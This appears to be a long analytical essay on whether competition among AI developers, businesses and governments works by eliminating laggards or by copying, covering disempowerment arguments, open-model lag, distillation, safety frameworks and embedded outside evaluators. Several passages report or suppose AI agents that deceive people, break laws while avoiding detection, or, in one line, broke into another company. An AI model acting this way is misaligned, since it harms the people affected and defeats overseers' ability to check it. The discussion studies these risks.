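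The researchers randomly chose 14 plants to receive five months of free help from an international consulting firm. Six control plants received only the first month, in which the consultants diagnosed problems but didn't help fix them. The consultants promoted 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and meeting daily to discuss problems. The treated plants increased their use of these practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the control plants.

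Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year. These plants had far fewer defects, held less inventory and produced about 9% more cloth. The researchers estimated that annual profits rose by around $300,000 per plant, while the consulting would have cost a firm about $250,000 at market rates. The sample included only 17 companies, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated plants were just the ones about to improve.

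The practices had been standard in factories elsewhere for decades, so neither complexity nor hidden failures can easily explain why the companies hadn't already adopted them. Bloom and his colleagues found that the owners had never heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. Several thought their quality was good enough because it was no worse than their neighbors'. The companies were also making money. Nelson and Winter's simulated firms likewise don't search while profits are satisfactory, and Haunschild and Miner's buyers noticed only striking outcomes.

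Competition didn't remove the badly run companies either. Tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and the capital needed to build a mill discouraged new competitors. Better-managed companies could have expanded and taken customers from the badly run ones, but their owners feared theft and were reluctant to give authority to anyone outside the family. The number of male relatives available to run plants predicted a company's size better than its management practices did. Selection was weak for the same companies that were slow to copy, so their inefficient methods could last for years.

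Bloom and three colleagues returned nine years after the experiment began and published their results in 2020. The original treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used significantly more of them than the control plants did. Many of the practices had spread to other plants owned by the same companies, where the consultants had not worked. Few had spread to other companies in the study, even though these were in the same industry and area. Managers most often blamed the losses on staff turnover and on directors who no longer had time for the new methods, so even a profitable plant could lose a practice when the person who looked after it left.

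## What arguments about AI competition assume

The Indian mill owners stayed in business for years without adopting practices that would have made them more money. Several influential arguments about artificial intelligence assume much harsher competition. According to these arguments, rivalry among companies and governments will push people out of important decisions, even if nobody wants this. But losing can mean going out of business, shrinking, or copying the winner, and it isn't always clear which of these outcomes the arguments refer to or which they depend on.

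### Models and the companies that make them

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may come to shape AI systems more than their designers do, and that it will favor selfish ones. "Selfish" here describes behavior that spreads a system at others' expense, intentionally or not. For example, one company might forbid its AI agent to break the law, while another tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better and agents like it to spread.

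His hypothetical story includes elimination, growth and copying. "Companies and countries that resist or barter with these trends will simply be outcompeted," he writes, while those that go along "will expand their influence." He later adds, "Corporations with less capable designs will copy more capable designs."

Hendrycks can treat elimination and emulation together because he defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates. A design propagates if its maker grows or if competitors imitate it. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions, but cake recipes do too. Samuel Bagg, a political theorist, thinks it quite likely that Darwinian principles apply to human society at some level of abstraction, but denies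 that social scientists must therefore change how they work. Similarly, meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't show that selection outweighs developers' deliberate choices.

For example, half of all AI agents might lack a rule against deceiving people, and companies might make 20% more copies of these than of the others. Selection alone would raise the deceptive agents' share from 50% to about 55% in one round of copying, and eventually to nearly 100%. But if developers retrained a tenth of the deceptive agents each round, the share would settle at 40%. If they retrained a fifth, it would fall to zero.

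Hendrycks would reply that competition discourages developers from doing this retraining. His argument about AI systems therefore depends on the claim that companies spending enough on safety will lose so much business that they give up or fail.

One of his own examples shows why failures among products can't establish this. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Microsoft survived the browser's failure by copying its rival, much as oil companies survived the closure of their old filling stations. AI developers likewise retire old models when they have better ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, also concerns "which AIs propagate most widely", but AI models could replace one another for decades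 without any developer closing.

### What happens to those who refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to companies and states. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because these institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles better, institutions will have less reason to look after people. Decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

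"Displaced" could describe several different events. A board may replace a manager who refuses to automate, and the company then survives but changes from within. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can't compete at all, which would be elimination. They expect states to adopt AI to maintain their power relative to other states. Relative power is a matter of rank, as in Rendall's version of the selection argument, and a state can lose rank without losing its independence.

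Some arguments about AI competition rely most clearly on elimination when the subject is culture. On this view, customs that badly harmed a community typically disappeared when the community lost out to others. This partly protected people, and AI might weaken that protection by keeping a harmful ideology alive without human followers.

Much of the argument does not depend on competition. A company with no competitors would still like to save on wages. A ruler with no foreign enemies might prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes or build up a following. People may stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to keep humans in those jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, doesn't mention competition when it sums up the core argument, which is that we should expect institutions to serve people less well once human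 thinking is no longer useful to them. But the argument needs competition to explain why a company or country that disliked this outcome couldn't simply refuse to take part.

Technological determinists emphasize how far technology follows its own course and shapes society, while historians who study particular inventions often find that people had real choices about how to design and use them. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that both can be right, at different scales. A society may have many choices in the short run, but over the long run military and economic competition limits which choices can last. He called this mechanism "military–economic adaptationism". It can work through conquest, growth or timely reform, so it doesn't always require elimination.

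In the early seventeenth century, Japan's shoguns took tight control of gun-making. They faced little threat from abroad, and Japanese firearms changed little for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1873 Japan was conscripting soldiers for a modern army. Nobody conquered Japan, although the shogun's government fell in 1868. Competition limited Japan's choices once foreign powers could reach it, and it responded mainly by copying them.

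*No True Scotland*, an essay that collects surprising technological choices by premodern societies, treats them as evidence that more paths are viable than we tend to assume. Japan supports both this view and Dafoe's, because two centuries is a short time in a theory of world history but a long time for a policy to last. Dafoe's argument is therefore more convincing about whether a country can refuse a powerful technology forever than about whether it can do so for the next 20 years.

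In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. He points out that people organize against technologies that threaten them. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ.

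This is a good reason to doubt any forecast in which nearly everyone submits quietly. But Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist will lose, and the Luddites did. The screenwriters are a better counterexample because they won limits on AI in their contract, though it may not bind studios elsewhere. Differences in regulation between Europe and its rivals would count against the claim only if Europe could keep its rules without falling steadily behind.

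### If the choice is to copy or die

One might reply that the distinction between elimination and emulation makes no practical difference here. If companies must automate or go bankrupt, every surviving company will be automated, whatever its managers want. Deliberate copying would then have the same result as blind selection, and it would be pointless to hope that leaders will choose differently.

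This reply holds when the penalty for refusing a practice is credible and prompt, and falls on those who lack the practice and few others. Financial exchanges came close to meeting these conditions in the 1990s. In 1996, traders on the floor of LIFFE, a London exchange, handled most trading in German government bond futures. By the end of 1998, almost all of that business had moved to an electronic exchange in Frankfurt, where trading was cheaper. LIFFE adopted electronic trading too, and closed its floor in 2000. Its managers probably could not have kept the floor traders, however much they valued them.

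Elimination and emulation can spread the same practice but have different effects on everything else. Imagine an industry of 100 firms, 50 of which employ people to check their AI systems' decisions and also have strict privacy rules. If these 50 firms go bankrupt, both practices disappear. If they dismiss their checkers and survive, half the industry still has strict privacy rules, as well as managers who remember how the checking worked, which would help if the firms later wanted to bring it back.

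### When the threat is weak or misread

The penalty for refusing AI could be large or small. Take two countries with equal economies, one of which refuses to let AI run its courts and ministries. If refusing lowers its annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, its economy will be about 5% smaller than the other's after 50 years, which voters might well accept. If refusing lowers growth by 3 points, the other economy will be more than four times as large.

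In the second case, the country that refused still exists, but its share of the two countries' combined economy has fallen from 50% to about 19%. Kulveit and colleagues' fears for humanity as a whole could therefore come true just because some economies grow faster than others, even if every country that refused stayed independent. But the citizens of those countries would still govern themselves, which differs from an outcome in which nobody could refuse.

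*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, asks how strong the pressure to compete is compared with leaders' interest in keeping control. That seems the right question, because without an estimate of the pressure we can't tell whether "eventually" in Kulveit and colleagues' claim about resisters means five years or five hundred.

The penalty may also come slowly. *Engines of Power*, which Dafoe wrote with Jeffrey Ding, argues that steam engines, electricity and computers changed warfare more deeply than individual weapons did, but that the military effects of such general-purpose technologies are delayed. The effects on industry were also delayed. American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rearranged their factories to suit the motors. If AI is similar, a government might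 lose little by waiting ten years, and it could learn from other governments' mistakes while it waited.

However, leaders may act on a threat that doesn't exist. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. A government that believes its rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead in AI will hurry to keep up, and the rival will see this and hurry too. Both then compete hard even if no such lead was ever possible.

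Copying can also spread practices that don't work. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) challenges the widespread assumption that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. It argues that when technologically equal powers fight for their existence, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. If that is right, countries that replace soldiers with machines because their rivals are doing so may all be weakening their armies, and they might not find out until the next major war. Copying in peacetime would spread such armies even though blind selection would work against them. Sharman had this kind of mistake in mind when he doubted that states learn accurately without frequent elimination.

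Sometimes the pressure to copy is real but has little to do with quality. Jedlička mentions the contest over railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Trains on the Great Western Railway's broad gauge outperformed their rivals in official British trials in 1845, but in 1846 Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines, largely because much more track already used it. The Great Western couldn't exchange wagons with its neighbors, and it finished converting its track to the narrower gauge in 1892. Companies may similarly have to use AI agents because their customers and suppliers do, even if all of them would have been better off keeping people in those jobs.

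### Agreement among a few

Competitors who know they are copying one another might agree to stop, which is impossible under blind selection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that such an agreement would be fairly easy to reach, because only a few companies and states lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. It also argues that if AI systems are honest and do what people want, they could warn leaders about where the competition is heading and help them coordinate.

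To see when such an agreement would last, suppose two companies each earn $100 million a year while employing people to check their AI systems. If one secretly stops checking, it earns $130 million a year and the other earns $60 million. If both stop, they earn $80 million each, because customers trust them less. In any single year, each company earns more by stopping, whatever the other does. But if the honest company also stops once it discovers the cheating, the cheat gains $30 million a year until then and loses $20 million a year afterward.

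A company that values next year's dollar at 90 cents would keep the agreement if it expected cheating to be discovered within four years, but not if it expected to get away with it for five. So inspections could persuade it to comply by exposing cheating sooner. They would help much less if a single year's lead were enough to drive the other company out of business, because the loser couldn't retaliate. Hendrycks acknowledges that global coordination could thwart natural selection, but says it would have to be unprecedented.

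An agreement among the leading developers would also leave out the many companies that use their models. The notes describe a plausible future with about 20 leading developers and hundreds of companies that adapt and sell their products. In that future, people who care about keeping humans in control are less likely to found these companies, so their views have less influence on the industry. Others with the same concerns join the industry but gradually change their minds because they want to believe that their work is good. The industry becomes less cautious through both selection and changes in people's views, without any company having to fail.

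Convincing the people in charge to favor an agreement might not be enough either. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a later post, argues that a personal AI for everyone would help only a little, because companies and states also act strategically to pursue their own goals. A chief executive might privately favor an agreement and still refuse to sign it because of her duties to shareholders. This makes agreement harder but not impossible, since companies do sign contracts and states do sign treaties.

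### Signs to look for

We can test much of this by watching companies and governments, but several obvious signs can mislead. Leaders may cite a rival because they fear it, or because doing so helps them win subsidies and fend off regulation. Internal documents are therefore more informative than speeches, as are statements about particular customers or contracts lost to a rival.

Slow adoption may mean that the threat is weak, or that an organization wants to adopt AI but can't. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", in which success depends on organizational culture. If so, an army may buy the same systems as its rival and still fail to use them well.

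A lack of reversals is also ambiguous, because organizations may keep using AI either because it works or because they have lost the ability to do without it. Subramanyam Sahoo develops the second possibility in a 2026 paper that *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarizes. In his account, institutions delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than people. People then lose the skills they no longer practice, which makes resistance increasingly difficult. Even a company that adopted AI by choice and had no competitors could become unable to stop using it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the company still has staff who could do the work.

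The table lists what we should expect to see under elimination, under copying in response to a real threat, and under copying when refusing would bring little penalty.

| What to check | Elimination | Copying under a real threat | Copying under little threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whether non-adopters vanish or convert** | They close or lose their independence, and few convert first | Most convert, and those that hold out lose business or rank | Some convert, while many others carry on unharmed |
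| **How long copying takes** | Little copying occurs, so change waits for failures and new entrants | Copying follows soon after losses to an adopter, if the organization is able to copy | Copying follows publicity, new standards or advice, whatever the adopters' results |
| **Whether leaders cite rivals** | They need not, because change doesn't depend on their reasons | They cite specific losses to rivals, in private as well as in public | They cite general trends, experts or prestige, or mention rivals mainly when lobbying |
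| **Whether what spreads pays** | Adopters survive more often than similar non-adopters | Adopters do better than similar holdouts, though all may do worse than before the practice spread | Adopters do no better than similar non-adopters |
| **Whether adopters reverse course** | Few do, and those that do are more likely to fail | Those that reverse alone soon lose ground, but they may reverse together by agreement | Many cut back or stop without losing ground, unless they have lost the skills to do so |

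## AI developers and the businesses that use AI

Since 2023, AI developers have copied one another a lot, and hardly any have gone out of business. They catch up with one another within months. The companies that buy their products are adopting AI more slowly, and three years is too short to tell whether businesses that do without it will fail.

### How far the followers trail

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the models. Most leading developers keep theirs secret. Developers of open-weight models usually have much less computing power than the leaders, so the delay before their models match the best closed ones roughly measures how long catching up takes.

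Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open model had to score higher. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models have roughly kept pace without narrowing the gap. The true gap may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and because leading developers don't release all their best models.

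Tests of particular skills mostly show longer delays. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the leading models by four to seven months on hacking tasks. Earlier open models had trailed by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven months for questions about assembling furniture.

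Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, report a faster trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began in September 2024. In the present era, of AI agents that carry out long tasks, they took 4.8 months to match one early leader and six to match another. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are a very small sample, and the leaders had improved on those first models by the time open models matched them. Epoch's method accounts for this improvement and shows no narrowing of the gap. Cloutier and colleagues also still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, although an open model may score higher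 on their tests.

### How a method spreads

The best-documented case of AI developers quickly matching a rival is the reasoning model, which works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, and hid the raw steps from users. DeepSeek and Alibaba had released previews by the end of November, and Google had released one in December. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, with its weights and a description of how it had trained the model. Anthropic and xAI had reasoning models by the end of February. Short delays like these don't prove copying, because developers may solve the same problem independently.

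Reasoning spread from one developer to most of its main rivals in under six months. Elimination alone would probably take decades to spread it as widely, even if AI developers closed as often as ordinary firms.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that such cases resemble the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others put serious effort into it, even with few details. But Cloutier and colleagues point out that every major laboratory was already publishing related research by mid-2024. Some followers would probably have developed reasoning models anyway, only later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on unusual machine-learning tasks, found that R1 came four months after o1-preview but did not fully catch up.

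Developers can also copy a rival's model by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a method usually called *distillation*. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. A competitor's accusation isn't proof, but there are other hints of copying. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, sometimes answered that it was ChatGPT. Copying reproduces useless details like this, though the answer may have come from ChatGPT text that other people had posted online.

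Distilled copies perform worse than the original, especially when they are small. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also gives reasons to doubt that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. The leaders copy the followers too, especially when the followers publish their work. This would explain why the delay has stayed at a few months. Copying keeps the followers competitive, but the leaders stay ahead because of their spending, much as Horowitz's theory predicts for expensive weapons.

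### How often the lead changes

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the highest score of any model for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead in turn up to June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

These figures count models, and a developer that replaces its own leading model hasn't lost the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so OpenAI kept the lead for 194 days. In 2025 three more OpenAI models, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, led in succession. The median for developers must therefore be longer than seven weeks. Every leader since 2023 has been American, and a separate comparison by Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Rank among the leading American developers changes much faster than membership of the leading group.

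### Who has left

A fair count of exits has to start from a list made before the outcome was known. In July and September 2023, 15 companies signed voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House. Five were start-ups whose main business was training large models: Anthropic, Cohere, Inflection, OpenAI and Stability AI. All five still existed at the end of 2025, but this is weak evidence that developers are safe from elimination. Even if 8% of such companies closed each year, roughly the rate for all American firms with employees, the chance that all five would last that long would be more than one in three.

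The best-known departures from the race to build large models were not closures either.

| Developer | What happened | What became of it | Elimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MosaicML | Databricks bought it in 2023 | The team went on training models for Databricks | Yes, by merger |
| Inflection | Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024 | The company turned to selling AI to businesses | No |
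| Adept | Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its staff in June 2024 | A small company remained | No |
| Character.AI | Google rehired its founders and took part of its research team in August 2024 | It kept its chatbot service but stopped building its own large models | No |
| 01.AI | It gave up training the largest models by early 2025 | It built products on other developers' models | No |
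| xAI | SpaceX bought it in February 2026 | It continued to develop its Grok models | Yes, by merger |

MosaicML and xAI ceased to exist as independent companies, but their methods didn't disappear. Character.AI and 01.AI survived by changing what they did. Inflection and Adept are harder to classify because both kept their names but lost most of the people who knew how to build their models. If we count teams instead of companies, each team survived and moved to a larger employer. Hiring a team is also a powerful form of copying, because the new employees bring the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli found to be so hard to steal.

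Closures may be rare because most of these companies haven't yet had to make a profit to survive. Alchian's criterion for survival was positive profits, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that AI companies aren't profitable yet, mainly because of the cost of research. Investors cover the losses, an exception that Friedman allowed for. If investors stopped doing so, several developers could fail in the same year, so the rarity of closures since 2023 is weak evidence about the next few years.

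### Safety frameworks and their escape clauses

Developers also copy one another's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which described levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need at each level. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Twelve companies had one by March 2025, and most of the newcomers had published close to the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, keeps a summary of these policies' common elements, last updated in December 2025.

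Companies in very different competitive positions, from Amazon to the Korean search company Naver, adopted the same kind of framework soon after making a public promise. This suggests they were copying others to gain acceptance. The frameworks may still have substance, but we can't tell from counting them whether anyone trains or tests models differently.

The three earliest frameworks all came to include provisions about rivals. In its October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which required it to first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted them.

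These clauses make sense for each company individually, since a safeguard does less good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without it. But when several companies adopt them, one company's lapse can spread to the rest. If three developers each promise to keep their safeguards only while the others do, one careless release can free all three from their promises, even if none of them has lost a customer.

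In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. The new policy did not promise a pause if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were racing ahead.

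This is the clearest case so far of a developer citing rivals as its reason for weakening a safety practice. It supports Hendrycks's claim that competition discourages caution, but it doesn't show that caution would have put Anthropic out of business. The company had just raised $30 billion, and Kaplan cited competitors in general, not particular customers lost because of the pledge. By pausing, Anthropic stood to lose its rank among the leading developers and, in its view, the influence over how AI develops that comes with it. The threat may still have been real, but nobody outside the company can tell how large it was, because Anthropic never publicly invoked the pledge.

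### A promise to match a rival

Seven months later, the copying went in the other direction. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Neither company had time to learn whether the practice worked. Both also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which they would use outside evaluators.

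Anthropic and OpenAI have since acted on their promises, though not to the same extent. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* give further terms. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The most detailed terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from statements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

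| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| **Access** | Internal tools and systems much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list |
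| **Publishing** | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| **What staff say** | No separate rule announced | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*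 (2026) reports that OpenAI itself described METR's assessment as less expansive than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

He is glad the program exists but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, and the published terms support his conclusion. The terms are still substantive, since METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and Apollo can tell the public what it wasn't able to examine. Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling describes part of what happened, because OpenAI adopted the language of employee-like access within a day and a more limited version of the practice two months later.

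OpenAI's motives are mixed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord. Still, OpenAI had good reason to want acceptance, because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and California had just sued it over its safety record. Outside access wasn't new to OpenAI either, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, months before either chief executive made his promise.

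Elsewhere, safety practices have spread more slowly than capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, open-weight models now match leading models' capabilities but are still less safe. We shouldn't expect the four-month delay to apply to both capabilities and safeguards, because a developer gains customers by copying a rival's capabilities, while much of the benefit of copying its safeguards goes to other people.

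### Businesses that use AI

In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, about 18% reported using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. The Bureau had broadened its question shortly before the November survey, so its earlier, lower figures aren't comparable. The survey counts a small shop and a large company equally. AI use is wider when measured by people rather than firms. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a survey of more than 2,000 Americans, published in April 2026, which found that half of employed AI users used it for work. Some of them may have done so without their employer deciding to adopt it.

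Closures can explain only part of the four-point rise. At 8% a year, about five firms in every 100 would close in eight months. If none of those five used AI and 30% of the new firms replacing them do, the share of users would rise by 1.6 points. Even with these generous assumptions, more than half of the increase would come from surviving firms that started using AI.

### Whether businesses follow their peers

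In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI services and gains from this fear, but it had no reason to exaggerate its customers' low returns. The executives described behavior similar to that of Lieberman and Asaba's rivals, who follow one another into investments they have doubts about.

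In a 2024 study, Johannes Dahlke and several colleagues looked for copying in firms' behavior rather than their answers. They used the text of company websites to identify firms that had adopted AI, and the links between the sites to map relationships among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Adoption was more likely among firms with links to others that had deep knowledge of AI, and in industries and regions where such knowledge was concentrated. This suggests that firms learn from their contacts. But a firm that already plans to use AI will also seek out partners who understand it, in which case the links would result from its interest in AI rather than cause it.

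Most American businesses that don't use AI seem to feel little pressure to adopt it. When Census Bureau researchers asked non-users in late 2023 and early 2024 why they didn't use AI, the main reason was that it didn't apply to their business. These businesses may have been mistaken, as the Indian mill owners were about management practices. Chatbots have also improved greatly since then, so a plumbing company that saw no use for one in 2023 might answer differently now.

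### What adopters gain

The best evidence of gains from AI comes from particular jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. The assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's best agents, and the others came to write more like them, so in this case AI itself spread good practice from one employee to another.

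Such gains are harder to find across whole firms. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to earnings or hours by 2024. In February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues reported on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected gains over the next three years.

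These results suggest that most holdouts haven't yet fallen far behind. They don't show that AI will disappoint, since the gains from electric motors also came late. Some adopters have even brought people back where the AI did badly, without giving up AI or suffering obvious harm. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 agents, but in 2025 it began hiring people again because its customer service had got worse. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts within weeks of replacing the staff with a voice bot.

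### Whether holdouts shrink or close

It is too early to see whether businesses that don't use AI close more often. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and failing firms often decline for several years before they close. Detailed official records of closures then take about two years to appear. Researchers will also have to separate the effect of AI from that of size, since large firms are more likely to use AI and less likely to close whether or not they use it.

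Older technologies give some idea of what to expect. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Those that bought robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years and added jobs, while firms without robots lost jobs. Tania Babina and three colleagues found that American companies that hired more AI specialists between 2010 and 2018 grew faster in sales and employment, mainly by creating new products. The companies that gained most were already large. In both studies, adopters grew faster than other firms, which could eventually matter as much as closures. Neither study covers chatbots, which a small firm can rent for a few dollars a month without hiring a specialist, so large adopters may have less of an advantage this time.

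Some companies have already shrunk because of AI even though they adopted it. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, announced a service built on GPT-4 in April 2023. Two weeks later it said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff. It had adopted AI earlier than most companies, but its customers could now get much the same help elsewhere for free.

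## Governments and AI

A company can lose half its market value in a day, as Chegg did, but a government has no market value to lose. No member of the United Nations has disappeared since 2017, when governments began publishing national plans for AI, so AI policies have spread only because surviving states adopted them. A government may adopt such a policy because it fears a rival, because it has seen the policy work elsewhere, or because modern states are now expected to have one. Fear of defeat is easy to see in the war in Ukraine but much harder to find in most national AI plans.

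### National strategies

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, report that 49 countries had one by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. About nine countries a year adopted a strategy both before and after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If fear of falling behind drove most governments, one would expect faster adoption after ChatGPT, though strategies take time to write and another 30 were in preparation. The order of adoption doesn't suggest fear of attack either. Canada was one of the safest countries in the world, while Ukraine, which had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, didn't approve its first plan until December 2020.

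Faveri and Bhasin read 74 of these strategies and recorded the goals, methods and principles in each. Support for research appeared in 71 and ethical use of AI in 68. Becoming an AI leader was a goal in 59, though few countries can lead if leading means being ahead of the others. Only 23 included human rights as a goal. Only 15 included national security, although governments may put military plans in separate documents. The study shows what governments adopted and when, but Faveri and Bhasin say the causes remain underexplored.

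Singh, Dua and Shehu, in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance*, use a *topic model* to look for links between countries. A topic model groups words that tend to occur together into topics, then estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. The Hellinger distance measures how much two documents differ in their mixtures of topics. If *p* and *q* are a topic's shares in the two documents, the distance is √(1 − Σ√(*pq*)), which runs from 0 for identical mixtures to 1 for documents with no topic in common. For example, a strategy that splits 70/30 between two topics is 0.07 from one that splits 60/40 and 0.46 from one that splits 10/90.

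Singh summarizes the results in *AI's Shadow Global Governance* (Project Syndicate, 2026). European Union countries cluster around balancing competitiveness with ethical concerns, and Latin American countries cluster around building on their existing digital infrastructure. Neither the United States nor China clusters with any other country. If most governments were copying the leading powers, their strategies should look more like the American or Chinese one.

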